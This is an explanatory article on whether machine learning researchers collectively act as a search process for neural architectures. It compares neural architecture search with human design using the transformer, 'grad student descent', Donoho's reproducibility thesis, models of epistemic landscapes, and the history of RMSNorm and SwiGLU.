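# The machine learning research community as a distributed search for neural architectures

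## What "human-designed" and "automatically found" architectures are

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The architecture is the part that training normally doesn't change, which includes what operations there are, how large they are, what order they run in, and which outputs feed which inputs. Researchers call an architecture "human-designed" if people worked it out, and "automatically found" if software proposed and tested candidates until one did well.

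The best-known human design is the transformer, the basis of today's large language models. Some researchers doubt that "designed" is the right word for it and its rivals. They argue that these architectures also came from a search, in which thousands of people informally tried variants and the ones that were published and adopted survived. If they are right, software that looks for architectures is taking over a search people were already doing, and measures of how far AI research has been automated should count it as such.

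The contrast is still in common use. A November post by the company doubleAI, *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), presents an AI agent that alters a network during training, under the line "Architecture is the last hand-designed piece." The title of an October paper, *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), draws the same contrast.

### One transformer block

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer to translate between languages. The model takes in text as a row of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. In the basic model, each vector is a list of 512 numbers. A stack of six identical layers, or blocks, processes the source sentence, and a second stack of six produces the translation. Each block in the first stack has two main parts.

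Self-attention moves information between positions in the sentence. The network multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with every position's key gives a set of scores, a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values in those shares:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

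Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so long keys produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that large scores push softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal, so they divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The block runs eight such computations, called heads, in parallel, each on vectors of 64 numbers, and joins the results.

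The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. Each part has a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the sum. The usual reasons, given in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), are that residual connections let the error signal flow back through the network more easily and layer normalisation keeps training stable.

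The numbers inside the matrices are weights, while the eight heads, the feed-forward width of 2,048 and the position of the normalisation step are part of the architecture. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) treats the same parts in a different order as a different architecture, and calls the 2017 arrangement "Post-LN" because normalisation comes last.

Researchers run ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to find out what it contributes. When Vaswani and colleagues replaced the eight heads with a single wide one, keeping computation constant, the translation score fell from 25.8 to 24.9 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations). Sixteen heads scored the same as eight, and thirty-two scored 25.4. Replacing the sine-wave formula that marks word positions with a learned version gave 25.7, practically no change.

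An ablation table is good evidence of which parts of a finished design matter, but not of where they came from. For example, a researcher could have settled on eight attention heads by reasoning about the design, or by trying 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and choosing based on the scores.

### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search (NAS) is software that proposes, tests and selects architectures within a space of options that people have defined. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace it back to at least the late 1980s. They write the problem as

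$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a),a)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(a)=\arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w,a)$$

The goal is to find the architecture in the allowed set $\mathcal{A}$ that has the lowest error on held-out data after training has set its weights. The inner problem, setting the weights, is ordinary training. The outer problem, choosing the architecture, is hard because checking a single candidate properly takes a whole training run.

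The standard description of NAS, from Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search*, has three parts.

- The **search space** is the set of candidates the search can reach. NAS-Bench-101, a public test collection, contains 423,624 architectures, and the space behind a network called NASNet contains about $10^{35}$. People draw the borders, usually around designs that already work: White and colleagues note that NAS-Bench-101 takes after ResNet and Inception, two human-designed image networks. A narrow space makes a good network easy to find and a truly new one unlikely.
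- The **search strategy** is the rule for deciding which candidate to try next. It can be as plain as random sampling. Evolutionary methods mutate the better candidates, and reinforcement learning adjusts a program that proposes them. Any strategy has to trade off exploring widely against improving what already looks good.
- **Performance estimation** is the test that stands in for real use. Full training is the simplest and usually too expensive, so researchers look for cheaper guesses, such as extrapolating from the early part of a training run.

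The scheme does not fit "one-shot" methods, in which similar candidates share weights. White and colleagues point out that search and estimation cannot be separated in these methods.

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, made the field popular, and one turn of their loop shows how the parts fit. The task was to sort the small photographs of a dataset called CIFAR-10 into ten classes. A controller, itself a small neural network, generates an architecture as a string of choices. For each layer it outputs a filter height from 1, 3, 5 or 7, a filter width from the same four numbers, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64. That makes 64 combinations per layer, before the choice of which earlier layers to connect to it. The software builds this network, trains it for 50 passes over 45,000 images and checks it on 5,000 others. The best accuracy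 in the last five passes, cubed, becomes the reward. The controller's own weights then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log P(a_t\mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1)\,(R_k-b)$$

where $m$ is the number of networks in the batch, $a_t$ is the $t$-th choice in a network's string, $R_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th network and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. Choices that went into a better-than-average network become more likely, and choices that went into a worse one become less likely. Then the controller samples again. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time, at a cost few laboratories could match, started with networks of six layers, added two more every 1,600 samples, and picked the best of 12,800.

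One search produced a 15-layer network with a 5.50% error rate. Zoph and Le ablated it just as people ablate human designs. The error rose to 7.97% without its skip connections (links that jump over layers) and to 5.56% with every possible skip connection. They called the design a local optimum, meaning that perturbing it made it worse. Their headline result, a prominent early example of automatic design, also involved a fair amount of human design. They allowed two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at layers 13 and 24, and added 40 filters to every layer after the search. The resulting network had a 3.65% error rate, compared with 3.74% for a comparable human design called DenseNet, though another DenseNet variant reached 3.46%.

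Newer systems don't choose from a fixed set of options. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), language-model agents proposed, coded and trained 1,773 designs. The abstract under the paper's earlier title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, contrasts this with older NAS, which it describes as "fundamentally limited to exploring human-defined spaces." Still, the agents' best designs mostly used proven components, such as convolutions and gates (which control how much of a signal passes).

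### Grad student descent

The claim that people also search for architectures began as a pun on gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In "grad student descent", a graduate student repeatedly adjusts the architecture instead.

Wiktionary's *graduate student descent* attributes the phrase to the computer scientist David McAllester. The page cites slides from a December 2011 talk in which Nicolas Pinto quoted McAllester saying it, and a 2015 tweet in which Tim Vieira, whose blog is called Graduate Descent, recalled getting that shorter form from McAllester in 2011. The earliest use on the page is an April 2011 tweet by Kat Scott, who offered it as "Phrase of the day." McAllester is the likely source, but nobody seems to have recorded the phrase being coined. In a podcast interview, Software Engineering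 Daily's *SED1272 Mark Saroufim* (2021), Saroufim claimed to have coined the term in an article, which cannot be right given the tweets. The interview is still useful for its explanation that the head of a lab with many students can run many experiments in parallel by assigning them to the students.

At first the joke was about hyperparameters, which are settings people fix before training, such as the size of each training step. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) gives a serious version of the same advice, a search strategy for a person tuning by hand. It suggests changing one setting at a time, always starting from the best configuration so far, and making coarse changes before fine ones. By 2019 the phrase covered whole architectures. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists it, along with "Babysitting", as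 a name for trying one network after another until time runs out. A survey in another field, *Bilevel methods for image reconstruction* (2021), calls the phrase "punny, but often accurate."

The fullest definition comes from *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019). Several graduate students measure the performance of a baseline, possibly the best published architecture, then try modifications "without a sound hypothesis." When one brings a marginal improvement, they keep going in that direction until they reach a local optimum, "often a publishable result". Then "an explanation is forged." The title refers to HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known.

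On this description, researchers stop searching when they have something to publish, which may be before the design is as good as it could get. And if they come up with explanations last, the reasons given in a paper are weak evidence of how its design arose, and the written record will make the field's designs look more deliberate than they were. However, Gencoglu and colleagues write as insiders and describe their paper as a discussion, and they do not count how many architectures came about this way.

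An undated parody by Antoniou, Pawlowski and colleagues took the joke further. It proposes "arXiv descent", in which graduate students go through the numbered papers on arXiv, the server where machine learning researchers post their preprints, and adapt the architecture of any paper that involves images. The method is "GPU-free and only requires a handful of graduate students", some of whom drop out at random. It finds AmoebaNet, which an automated evolutionary search had produced. Because the search covers the whole literature, the joke is close to the serious claim that the research community is a distributed search for architectures.

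### Three versions of the claim

People who say that human designs came out of a search can mean quite different things.

The **weak version**, that trial and error contributed to human designs, is hard to deny. An author note in the transformer paper credits Niki Parmar with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". Salesforce's *A Domain Specific Language for Automated RNN Architecture Search* says that human designers go through "a surprisingly large amount of trial and error", almost regardless of experience. But the transformer note also credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace the older recurrent networks with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer with proposing multi-head attention. The weak version leaves open whether the trials produced the ideas or only refined them.

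The **middle version** is that the research community as a whole works as a search procedure. This does not follow from the weak version, because many labs can tinker without forming a single search if they don't learn of each other's results, or if how well an architecture works has little effect on whether they adopt it.

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, argues that architectures develop through a form of evolution, with new design choices as variation, benchmark results as selection and the reuse of components as heredity. Across 568 published ablations, removing a component hurt performance in 68% of cases, was neutral in 19% and helped in 13%. Only 1 to 6% of mutations help in the organisms Spiro compares, and Spiro attributes the difference to researchers looking where they expect to find improvements. The 13%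 figure is uncertain because a language model extracted 795 of the 935 experiments in the full dataset, and the 140 curated manually included no helpful changes. Ablations also test variations on designs that had already succeeded, so they don't sample what researchers tried along the way.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It compares a family tree of human designs, with citations as the branches, to trees from an AI-run search. The human tree looks more like those from the search without performance-based selection than those from the search with it. The community may select only loosely for performance, or citation may be a bad proxy for descent, since papers cite plenty of work they did not build on.

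The **strong version** is that human and automated design no longer differ in kind, only in degree, such as in speed and cost. It requires the middle version to be true, and much more. Some of its appeal comes from how similar the two activities have begun to look. *AI-GAs* (2019), which predicted that search would replace hand design, already described the standard image benchmarks as "highly optimized by armies of human scientists." The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning a training setup for the language model GPT-2 by hand, then let an agent take over for one night. The agent found adjustments he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

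Automated systems also borrow from the research community. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) instructs its agent to produce architectures that could realistically be accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the field's main conferences. *Discovered, Not Designed* connects several searches through a shared ledger. When one search "publishes" a change, the system retrains it on the other searches' tasks and records how well it performs.

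O'Reilly's *What is neural architecture search?* argues that NAS is not fully automated because its search spaces rely on human-designed architectures. The "automatic" designs are therefore partly human, which blurs the contrast. There may still be a difference in kind, since people could change the space they were searching, while the 2016 controller could only choose from the options it was given. An agent that writes its own code has no fixed set of options, so whether this difference applies to current systems depends on whether they explore designs that people had not already tried.

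## What it takes for a research community to count as a search

The middle version of the claim, that the research community as a whole works as a search procedure, is only worth testing if a community could fail the test. Trial and error is too low a bar, because almost everything people do involves some of it. A more demanding definition has five conditions:

1. There are candidates, meaning alternative designs for the same job.
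2. People or programs keep generating candidates that nobody has tried.
3. A test allows comparison between candidates, including candidates from different labs.
4. Candidates that do well on the test tend to survive, and they survive because they did well.
5. New candidates start from the survivors.

*Without Miracles* (Cziko, 1995), a book about selection in biology, thought and technology, describes some processes that meet only part of this list. Someone at a locked door with ten keys has candidates and a way to test them, but can't make an eleventh key if none fits. A thief guessing the PIN of a stolen bank card can try all 10,000 four-digit numbers, but a wrong number gives no hint about which to try next. Finding the best amount of fertiliser for a crop is easier, because amounts close to the best one also do well, so each trial helps show which amount to try next.

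The thief is still searching in the ordinary sense, and so is a NAS program that samples at random. The fifth condition is there because the middle version is true only if today's architectures also descend from earlier winners and labs build on each other's winners.

### The conditions in machine learning practice

Researchers have published many candidate designs, and keep publishing more. These are variants of a layer or a block for the same few tasks, such as classifying images or predicting text. Researchers test them on shared datasets and leaderboards. A leaderboard ranks entries by their score on the same data, so a lab can compare its design with one from a lab it has never dealt with, though the scores are not always reliable.

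Researchers retain a design by citing it and copying its code, and someone may eventually make it the default in a software library. In the blog post *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes statistical methods as defaults, which let users act automatically and think about something else. Library defaults do the same for architectures. A researcher who never thinks about where layer normalisation goes will reuse whichever position the library's developers chose. Defaults therefore preserve successful designs very well, but they can also preserve a design long after people have stopped comparing it with alternatives.

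Shared code makes it easier to start from the surviving architectures. The Stanford statistician David Donoho gives a description of academic machine learning research that closely matches the fifth condition. He says researchers fetch the data, code and models that others have shared, modify some of them and share the result.

The community has no single objective, however. A neural architecture search program optimises one measure, or a few, that someone chose before it started. Researchers want accuracy, speed, low memory use, stable training and code that is easy to change, but they weigh these differently. A design that suits one lab may not suit another, so the community tends to keep a range of designs rather than a single best one.

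Failed variants also tend to go unpublished. Zoph and Le's controller learned from bad networks as well as good ones, but when a lab drops a failed variant without publishing, other labs learn nothing from it and may try the same thing again. Leaderboards record some losing entries, but only the ones people chose to submit. Unpublished failures waste effort and make the written record look more successful than the work behind it. The community can still count as a search, because biological evolution keeps no list of failed mutations either.

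### Donoho's frictionless reproducibility

A search makes little progress in a decade if each step takes years. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of machine learning's steps to "frictionless reproducibility", whose effects he thinks outsiders mistake for an approaching AI singularity. It has three ingredients: shared data, shared code that lets others rerun the whole experiment exactly, and challenges in which researchers compete on a public dataset, with a fixed measure of performance and a leaderboard. "Frictionless" means that a researcher can be running another team's experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes of hearing about it.

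Donoho shows what each ingredient contributes by taking it away:

| Missing ingredient | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Exploratory data analysis | There is no defined task, so nothing focuses people on improving a score |
| Code sharing | The $1 million Netflix challenge | Competitors can't build on each other's methods |
| Data sharing | Clinical research on private patient records | There is no common dataset |

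Shared data and challenges make candidates comparable, and shared code lets people start from the winners. The Netflix Prize came close to meeting the five conditions. It had many candidates and a precise test, but without widespread code sharing it was closer to many private searches ranked on a common leaderboard.

Donoho thinks that when a community has all three ingredients and cares about the results, a new institution appears, which he calls a "frictionless research exchange". Someone reproduces a result, tweaks it and posts a higher score, which prompts others to do the same. As the time needed to reproduce a result falls towards zero, so does the time a field needs to adopt a new method. Donoho's examples include ResNet and the transformer, which other researchers quickly used in thousands of works.

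In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and people invested heavily in its descendants. Donoho believes that other architectures could have produced the same jump in performance, and that if someone had entered one that year, it might have had generations of improved descendants. Nobody can rerun history to test this. If he is right, the community's search is like simple hill climbing in that where it ends up depends on where it started, which is a weakness.

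One of Donoho's own examples counts against the fourth condition. Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, spread quickly. Within a few meetings, a collaborator went from asking whether to trust it to insisting that nobody would take their work seriously without it. After studying Seurat and some of its competitors, Donoho concluded that it spread because it was easy to adopt and made attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations." Less friction speeds up the spread of the tools that are easiest to adopt, which may not be the ones that work best. Donoho suspects a similar bias within machine learning, where polished deep learning code draws people away from tree-based methods for tabular data. If few people enter tree-based methods in challenges, the community doesn't learn how they compare with deep learning.

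The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Donoho's article with 16 discussions. Lorena Barba objects in her title, "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction", and Juliana Freire asks in hers whether the approach can scale beyond machine learning. Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, agrees that reproducibility is worth pursuing but denies that it guarantees quality, because researchers can be open and honest and still do bad science. Gelman also doubts that machine learning has got as far as Donoho suggests, because he has heard computer scientists complain that much prominent conference work still can't be reproduced.

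Gelman blames incentives for this. A professor may supervise many students who each need several conference papers a year, and each paper has to present a breakthrough. Few labs can make progress that fast. One way to produce results anyway is to tune a method to the particular problem and leave some of the details out of the paper. This is Gelman's most serious point for the search claim, because it means a design can pass the test without being better. Gelman also complains that competitions are narrow. The last complaint is that Donoho approves of the view that only research with all three ingredients is fully empirical science, which would exclude nearly everything scientists did until recently.

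A reader of the blog post called Donoho naive about the commercial and legal reasons for not sharing. Donoho acknowledged that big AI companies other than Meta often kept their data and models to themselves, but he expected their advantage to be temporary. Three years later, the strongest models still come from companies that keep them closed. Those companies can read everything the open community publishes, while the open community sees only part of what they try. A growing part of the search may therefore be happening inside a few firms, and the conditions might hold within each firm but not across the field.

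### Blind variation

Community search is easy to confuse with a theory of creativity that the psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960. Campbell proposed that people think creatively by blind variation and selective retention: they produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) defends the theory and corrects several misreadings of it, including Simonton's own. Campbell did not base the theory on Darwin and never said the variations had to be random. He later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", a clearer term that never caught on.

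Simonton turns the idea into a measure. Let $p$ be the initial probability that a person comes up with an idea, $u$ how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ how well the person knew that usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea's "sightedness" is

$$s = p \times u \times v$$

An idea that comes to mind at once, works perfectly and was certain to work has a sightedness of 1. Simonton's example of a moderately creative idea, where the person had little more than a hunch, has $p=0.1$, $u=0.9$ and $v=0.5$, which gives a sightedness of 0.045.

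Campbell's theory describes thoughts in one person's head, whereas community search concerns what happens to designs once other people can see them. Simonton once applied the theory to whole creative products but now regards that as a distortion, so anyone who cites Campbell to support the search claim is using the theory in a way that a leading advocate has rejected. Community search also doesn't require blind variation, since a researcher can have excellent reasons for a variant that still has to compete with everyone else's.

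One criticism of Campbell does apply to machine learning research. Gabora (2013) points out that when an artist makes a series of sketches, each sketch changes the criteria for judging the next, so the sketches never compete on the same terms. Benchmarks largely avoid this problem because the measure stays fixed while the designs change. The problem returns when researchers switch benchmarks because new designs have made different tasks interesting. It is then hard to tell whether the later winners would have beaten the earlier ones.

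### The division of cognitive labour

Philosophers of science ask a related question about how scientists should spread themselves across different approaches. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens modelled scientists who choose projects by weighing how much they would contribute against the reward they could expect. Under certain assumptions, self-interested scientists in these models divide themselves in the way that is best for the community.

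Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built a simulation closer to a search. Their landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents a research approach, and its height represents the significance of what a scientist would learn there. Two hills rise from an otherwise flat plain. The simulated scientists start on the plain and can't see the whole map. They mark the squares they explore, and the marks stand for publications. "Controls" ignore everyone else and climb when they find a slope. "Followers" look at the eight squares around them and move to a better one that somebody has already explored, if there is one. "Mavericks" prefer squares nobody has explored.

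Ten mavericks nearly always found both peaks, and quickly, while ten followers never did. Even 200 followers found both in only 12% of runs, often because they circled on each other's trails. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of significant squares explored from 17% to 28%, partly because the mavericks' trails led followers to new places.

These results have not held up well. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original code and found errors in two of the three strategies. On the plain, for example, a control stood still 98% of the time, although the published rule had it walking in a straight line. They also tried two very simple strategies on the same landscape:

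| Strategy, ten scientists | Runs that found both peaks | Average cycles when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Followers (Weisberg and Muldoon) | 0% | none succeeded |
| Controls (Weisberg and Muldoon) | 95% | 6,075 |
| Straight lines, no climbing (Alexander and colleagues) | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Random steps on the plain, then climbing (Alexander and colleagues) | 98.9% | 249 |
| Mavericks (Weisberg and Muldoon) | 99% | 80 |

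The comparison is not perfectly even, since followers had only 1,000 cycles and the controls had 50,000. Alexander and colleagues found that on more rugged landscapes, learning from others helped only under certain conditions, which depend on features of the landscape that scientists may be unable to know. Thoma's *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (2015) also attributes Weisberg and Muldoon's results to implausible modelling choices, but presents another model in which a mix of explorers and followers does help, with one restriction.

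In the simulations, a group of controls is many separate searches, because no control uses another's results. Followers are much closer to a single search, because they read each other's marks and build on them, yet they do worse than controls. A research community can therefore meet all five conditions and still search badly. We can't judge from these models how well the machine learning community searches, because in them research costs nothing, everyone agrees on what is significant, and the hills never move. Real training runs cost money, and researchers disagree about which goals matter.

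### Competition as discovery

The economist Friedrich Hayek had a different reason for thinking that uncoordinated people can find things out. In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he argued that competition, like a race, makes sense only when nobody knows the result in advance. People learn from prices what others want and how urgently, and so where it is worth looking for something better.

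Hayek's market has no single ranking of aims, and he concluded that its output cannot be added up into one total and called a maximum. Similarly, researchers with different aims can discover useful designs by competing, but it makes little sense to say that their community has found the best architecture without specifying for whom. Donoho's leaderboards make machine learning less like Hayek's market, because everyone on a leaderboard is trying to improve the same score. Hayek also distinguished market competition, which reveals temporary facts such as who can supply something cheaply this month, from the work of scientists, who look for general regularities whose value can be established over a long time. Architectures are somewhere in between, since a design that suits today's chips may not suit the next generation.

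Hayek also noticed that nobody can check how well competition works in the cases where it is useful, because checking would require already knowing the answer. One can check in an artificial setting where the observer knows all the facts, but the result there is of little interest. NAS-Bench-101 is such a setting. It trained every architecture in its collection, so the best one is known. Outside such settings nobody knows the best architecture, so it makes sense to compare community search with the available alternatives rather than with perfection, as Hayek recommended for markets. The main alternative is automated search with a similar budget.

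### Three hard cases

Suppose a researcher derives a design from theory and it works the first time. This is plausible, since the transformer's division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ came with an argument about variance. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, would still explain the success by selection. They argue that a process can meet a requirement only through luck, selection or prior guidance, and that prior guidance must itself come from luck or earlier selection. Here, the theory that guided the researcher would have survived earlier tests.

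That reply may be true of knowledge in general, but it is too broad to be useful here, because it would make every successful design the product of a search, however its inventor arrived at it. It is better to separate a design's origin from its adoption. The researcher did not search for the design, but the community may have, if others compared it with rivals and adopted it because it did better. Adopting it because of the derivation alone would not count as a search. And if most successful architectures worked first time, the community's selection would rule out very few designs, and the search claim would explain very little.

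FlashAttention, released in 2022, is hard to classify for a different reason. It computes the same self-attention function as before but runs faster because it moves less data between a chip's fast and slow memory. It is a new implementation and not a new candidate architecture, since the arrangement of operations in the network stays the same. On a leaderboard that measures only accuracy, it would tie with the earlier implementation. Donoho complains that the field gives little credit for doing something equally well but far more efficiently, which he calls "resource blindness". Yet researchers adopted FlashAttention widely, so they evidently select for speed even where leaderboards don't. Faster attention also changes the competition between architectures, because a rival that used to be faster may lose that advantage. A history of the search should therefore include FlashAttention, though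 not as an architecture that the search found.

The last case is a lone inventor whose idea goes ignored for years. Donoho notes that a solitary researcher can share code and data perfectly and still produce no progress, because progress takes a community that cares about building on the best work. During those years the idea is a candidate that nobody else has tested. If others later find the old paper and build on it, the literature has preserved the idea long enough for it to join the search. If they reinvent the idea without knowing about the paper, the first invention played no part in the search, and the community made the same discovery twice. One such case is compatible with the search claim, because searches miss things, as Weisberg and Muldoon's followers did when they could only see the squares next to them. If good ideas routinely waited for years for reasons unrelated to their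 performance, the fourth condition would fail.

### Whether the claim is empty

Many researchers propose different architectures for the same jobs and test them in ways that allow comparison across labs. The results affect which designs other people adopt, and new designs start from the adopted ones. A process with these features is a search, whether or not anyone directs it, so the research community is a search.

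The first premise is safe. The second holds where there are public benchmarks and mostly fails for work inside closed companies. The third is the most doubtful, given how Seurat spread and how closely the human family tree of designs resembled that of an AI-run search without performance-based selection. But it requires only that better performance somewhat raise a design's chances of adoption, and ease of use can matter as well. The way researchers share and modify code gives the fourth good support.

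The fifth premise is a definition, and some people will reject it because they think a search needs a searcher with a goal. By their definition, the community isn't a search and would be better called a "selection process", but the other premises would still need the same evidence.

A more damaging objection is that if any trial and error counts as search, it is uninformative to say that human designs came out of a search. Campbell's theory faced the same charge. Campbell wrote that gaining knowledge must involve "fumbling in the dark", since it means going beyond what people already know, and Cziko concedes that this can look true by definition. Cziko answers that some things come to fit without selection. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and use the marks it leaves to guide the cutting. The lock supplies the shape, so nobody has to try a series of keys and discard the ones that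 fail. Copying a program onto a second computer also gives that computer new abilities without trial and error.

Theory could have determined the shape of architectures, as a lock determines the shape of its key. Labs could have copied each other's designs without improving them, or people could have adopted architectures because of who published them. Any of these would make the middle version of the claim false, so it is testable, provided its defenders keep to the five conditions and don't switch to Bickhard and Campbell's wider sense of selection when a case goes against them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) makes a similarly limited claim about language models, that competition between them selects for better internal representations only under explicit assumptions of heredity, variation and selection.

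The conditions can also hold to different degrees. In principle, people could measure how many adopted designs had beaten tested rivals before they spread, how much a better score raises the odds of adoption, and how many new designs reuse code from earlier winners. A field with low numbers on all three would have plenty of trial and error but hardly any community search.

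## Where new architectural ideas come from

Researchers can arrive at a new variant by trying changes without knowing which will help, by making an informed guess, or by deriving the change from something they want the network to do. The community can search in any of these ways, but better guesses lead to fewer failed trials.

The transformer block is a useful case because its history is well documented. Language models in 2026 mostly still alternate attention with feed-forward networks and use residual connections. Researchers have changed most of the details:

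| Part of the block | 2017 | Common in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of normalisation | After attention and after the feed-forward network | Before each of them |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Feed-forward activation | ReLU | SwiGLU |
| Word order | Sine waves added to the input | Rotary embedding (RoPE) inside attention |
| Keys and values | Separate for every head | Shared by groups of heads |

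*Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) describes RoPE, RMSNorm and SwiGLU as a template the field has converged on. The larger test models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) have all five changes.

Hardly any of this is in the table of variants that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. They varied the size and number of the parts, some training settings and the position encoding, but not the activation or normalisation. Shrinking the keys from 64 numbers to 16 lowered the translation score from 25.8 to 25.1. This led to their only architectural suggestion from the table, that something more sophisticated than a dot product might be better for comparing queries with keys, but the standard block still uses the dot product nine years later.

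### Normalisation

In the 2017 block, the output of each part is $\text{LN}(x+F(x))$, where $F$ is attention or the feed-forward network and LN is layer normalisation. The newer order is $x+F(\text{LN}(x))$, which leaves an uninterrupted path from the bottom of the network to the top.

The old order was hard to train and needed a warm-up, in which training begins with tiny steps and gradually enlarges them. Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of the warm-up in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. Without it, a translation model that normally scored around 34 BLEU got 8.45. With a short warm-up of 500 steps, it got either 31.16 or 2.77, depending on the maximum step size. They also proved, for a simplified network at the start of training, that the old order produces large gradients near the output and the new order keeps them under control.

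This apparent derivation came after the change. Baevski and Auli had used the new order in 2018, two other groups had used it in 2019 to train deeper models, and several software systems already included it. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports that all current implementations had adopted it by then. However, *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that the old order usually gives better results when training succeeds, so researchers seem to have preferred reliable training to the best final score.

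RMSNorm began as an informed guess. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and left it out to save time:

$$\bar a_i=\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j^2}}\;g_i$$

Here $a_i$ is one of the $n$ numbers and $g_i$ is a learned scale. In an older, recurrent translation model, LayerNorm scored 22.6 BLEU and took 665 seconds per thousand training steps, while RMSNorm scored 22.4 and took 501. Zhang and Sennrich also tried dividing by the vector's Euclidean length, which differs from RMSNorm only by the constant factor $\sqrt{n}$. This scored 20.7, worse than the 21.7 they got without normalisation. They suggest that the scale has to grow with $n$, a hypothesis they offered after seeing this result.

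The LLaMA family and most other open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), although many image models kept LayerNorm. The stated reason for using RMSNorm has changed. Zhang and Sennrich presented it as faster than LayerNorm with similar quality, whereas *Instella* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, cites more stable training. Someone who read only the later paper would misunderstand why RMSNorm was first tried.

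### Gated activations

The 2017 feed-forward network multiplies its input by a matrix, sets negative results to zero (an activation function called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first step with a gated linear unit, which Dauphin and colleagues had proposed for convolutional language models. A gated unit multiplies the input by two matrices, usually passes one result through an activation function, and then multiplies the two results together number by number. SwiGLU uses an activation called Swish:

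$$\text{FFN}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x)=\big(\text{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2,\qquad \text{Swish}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the gate needs an extra matrix, Shazeer narrowed the hidden layer from 3,072 numbers to 2,048 to keep the computation constant. He then trained eight versions of the same model. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tests.

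| Version | Held-out log-perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE average | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 |
| GLU (gate with sigmoid) | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear (gate with no activation) | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
| ReGLU (gate with ReLU) | 1.645 | **84.67** | 73.66 |
| GEGLU (gate with GELU) | **1.633** | 84.12 | 73.96 |
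| SwiGLU (gate with Swish) | 1.636 | 84.36 | **74.56** |

Every gated version had lower perplexity than every ungated one. Choosing among the gated versions is much harder. A different one does best in each column. Shazeer also repeated shorter runs to measure the noise, and in these GEGLU and SwiGLU differed by 0.002, while the standard deviation across SwiGLU runs was 0.010. The experiment gave good reason to adopt a gate, but almost none to prefer SwiGLU to GEGLU.

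Shazeer doesn't try to explain the result: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." In his table, the bilinear version has lower perplexity than the original sigmoid gate even though it has no activation to act as a switch, which counts against the easy explanation that gates help by letting the network control the flow of information. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, and proposes an explanation based on how gates affect training.

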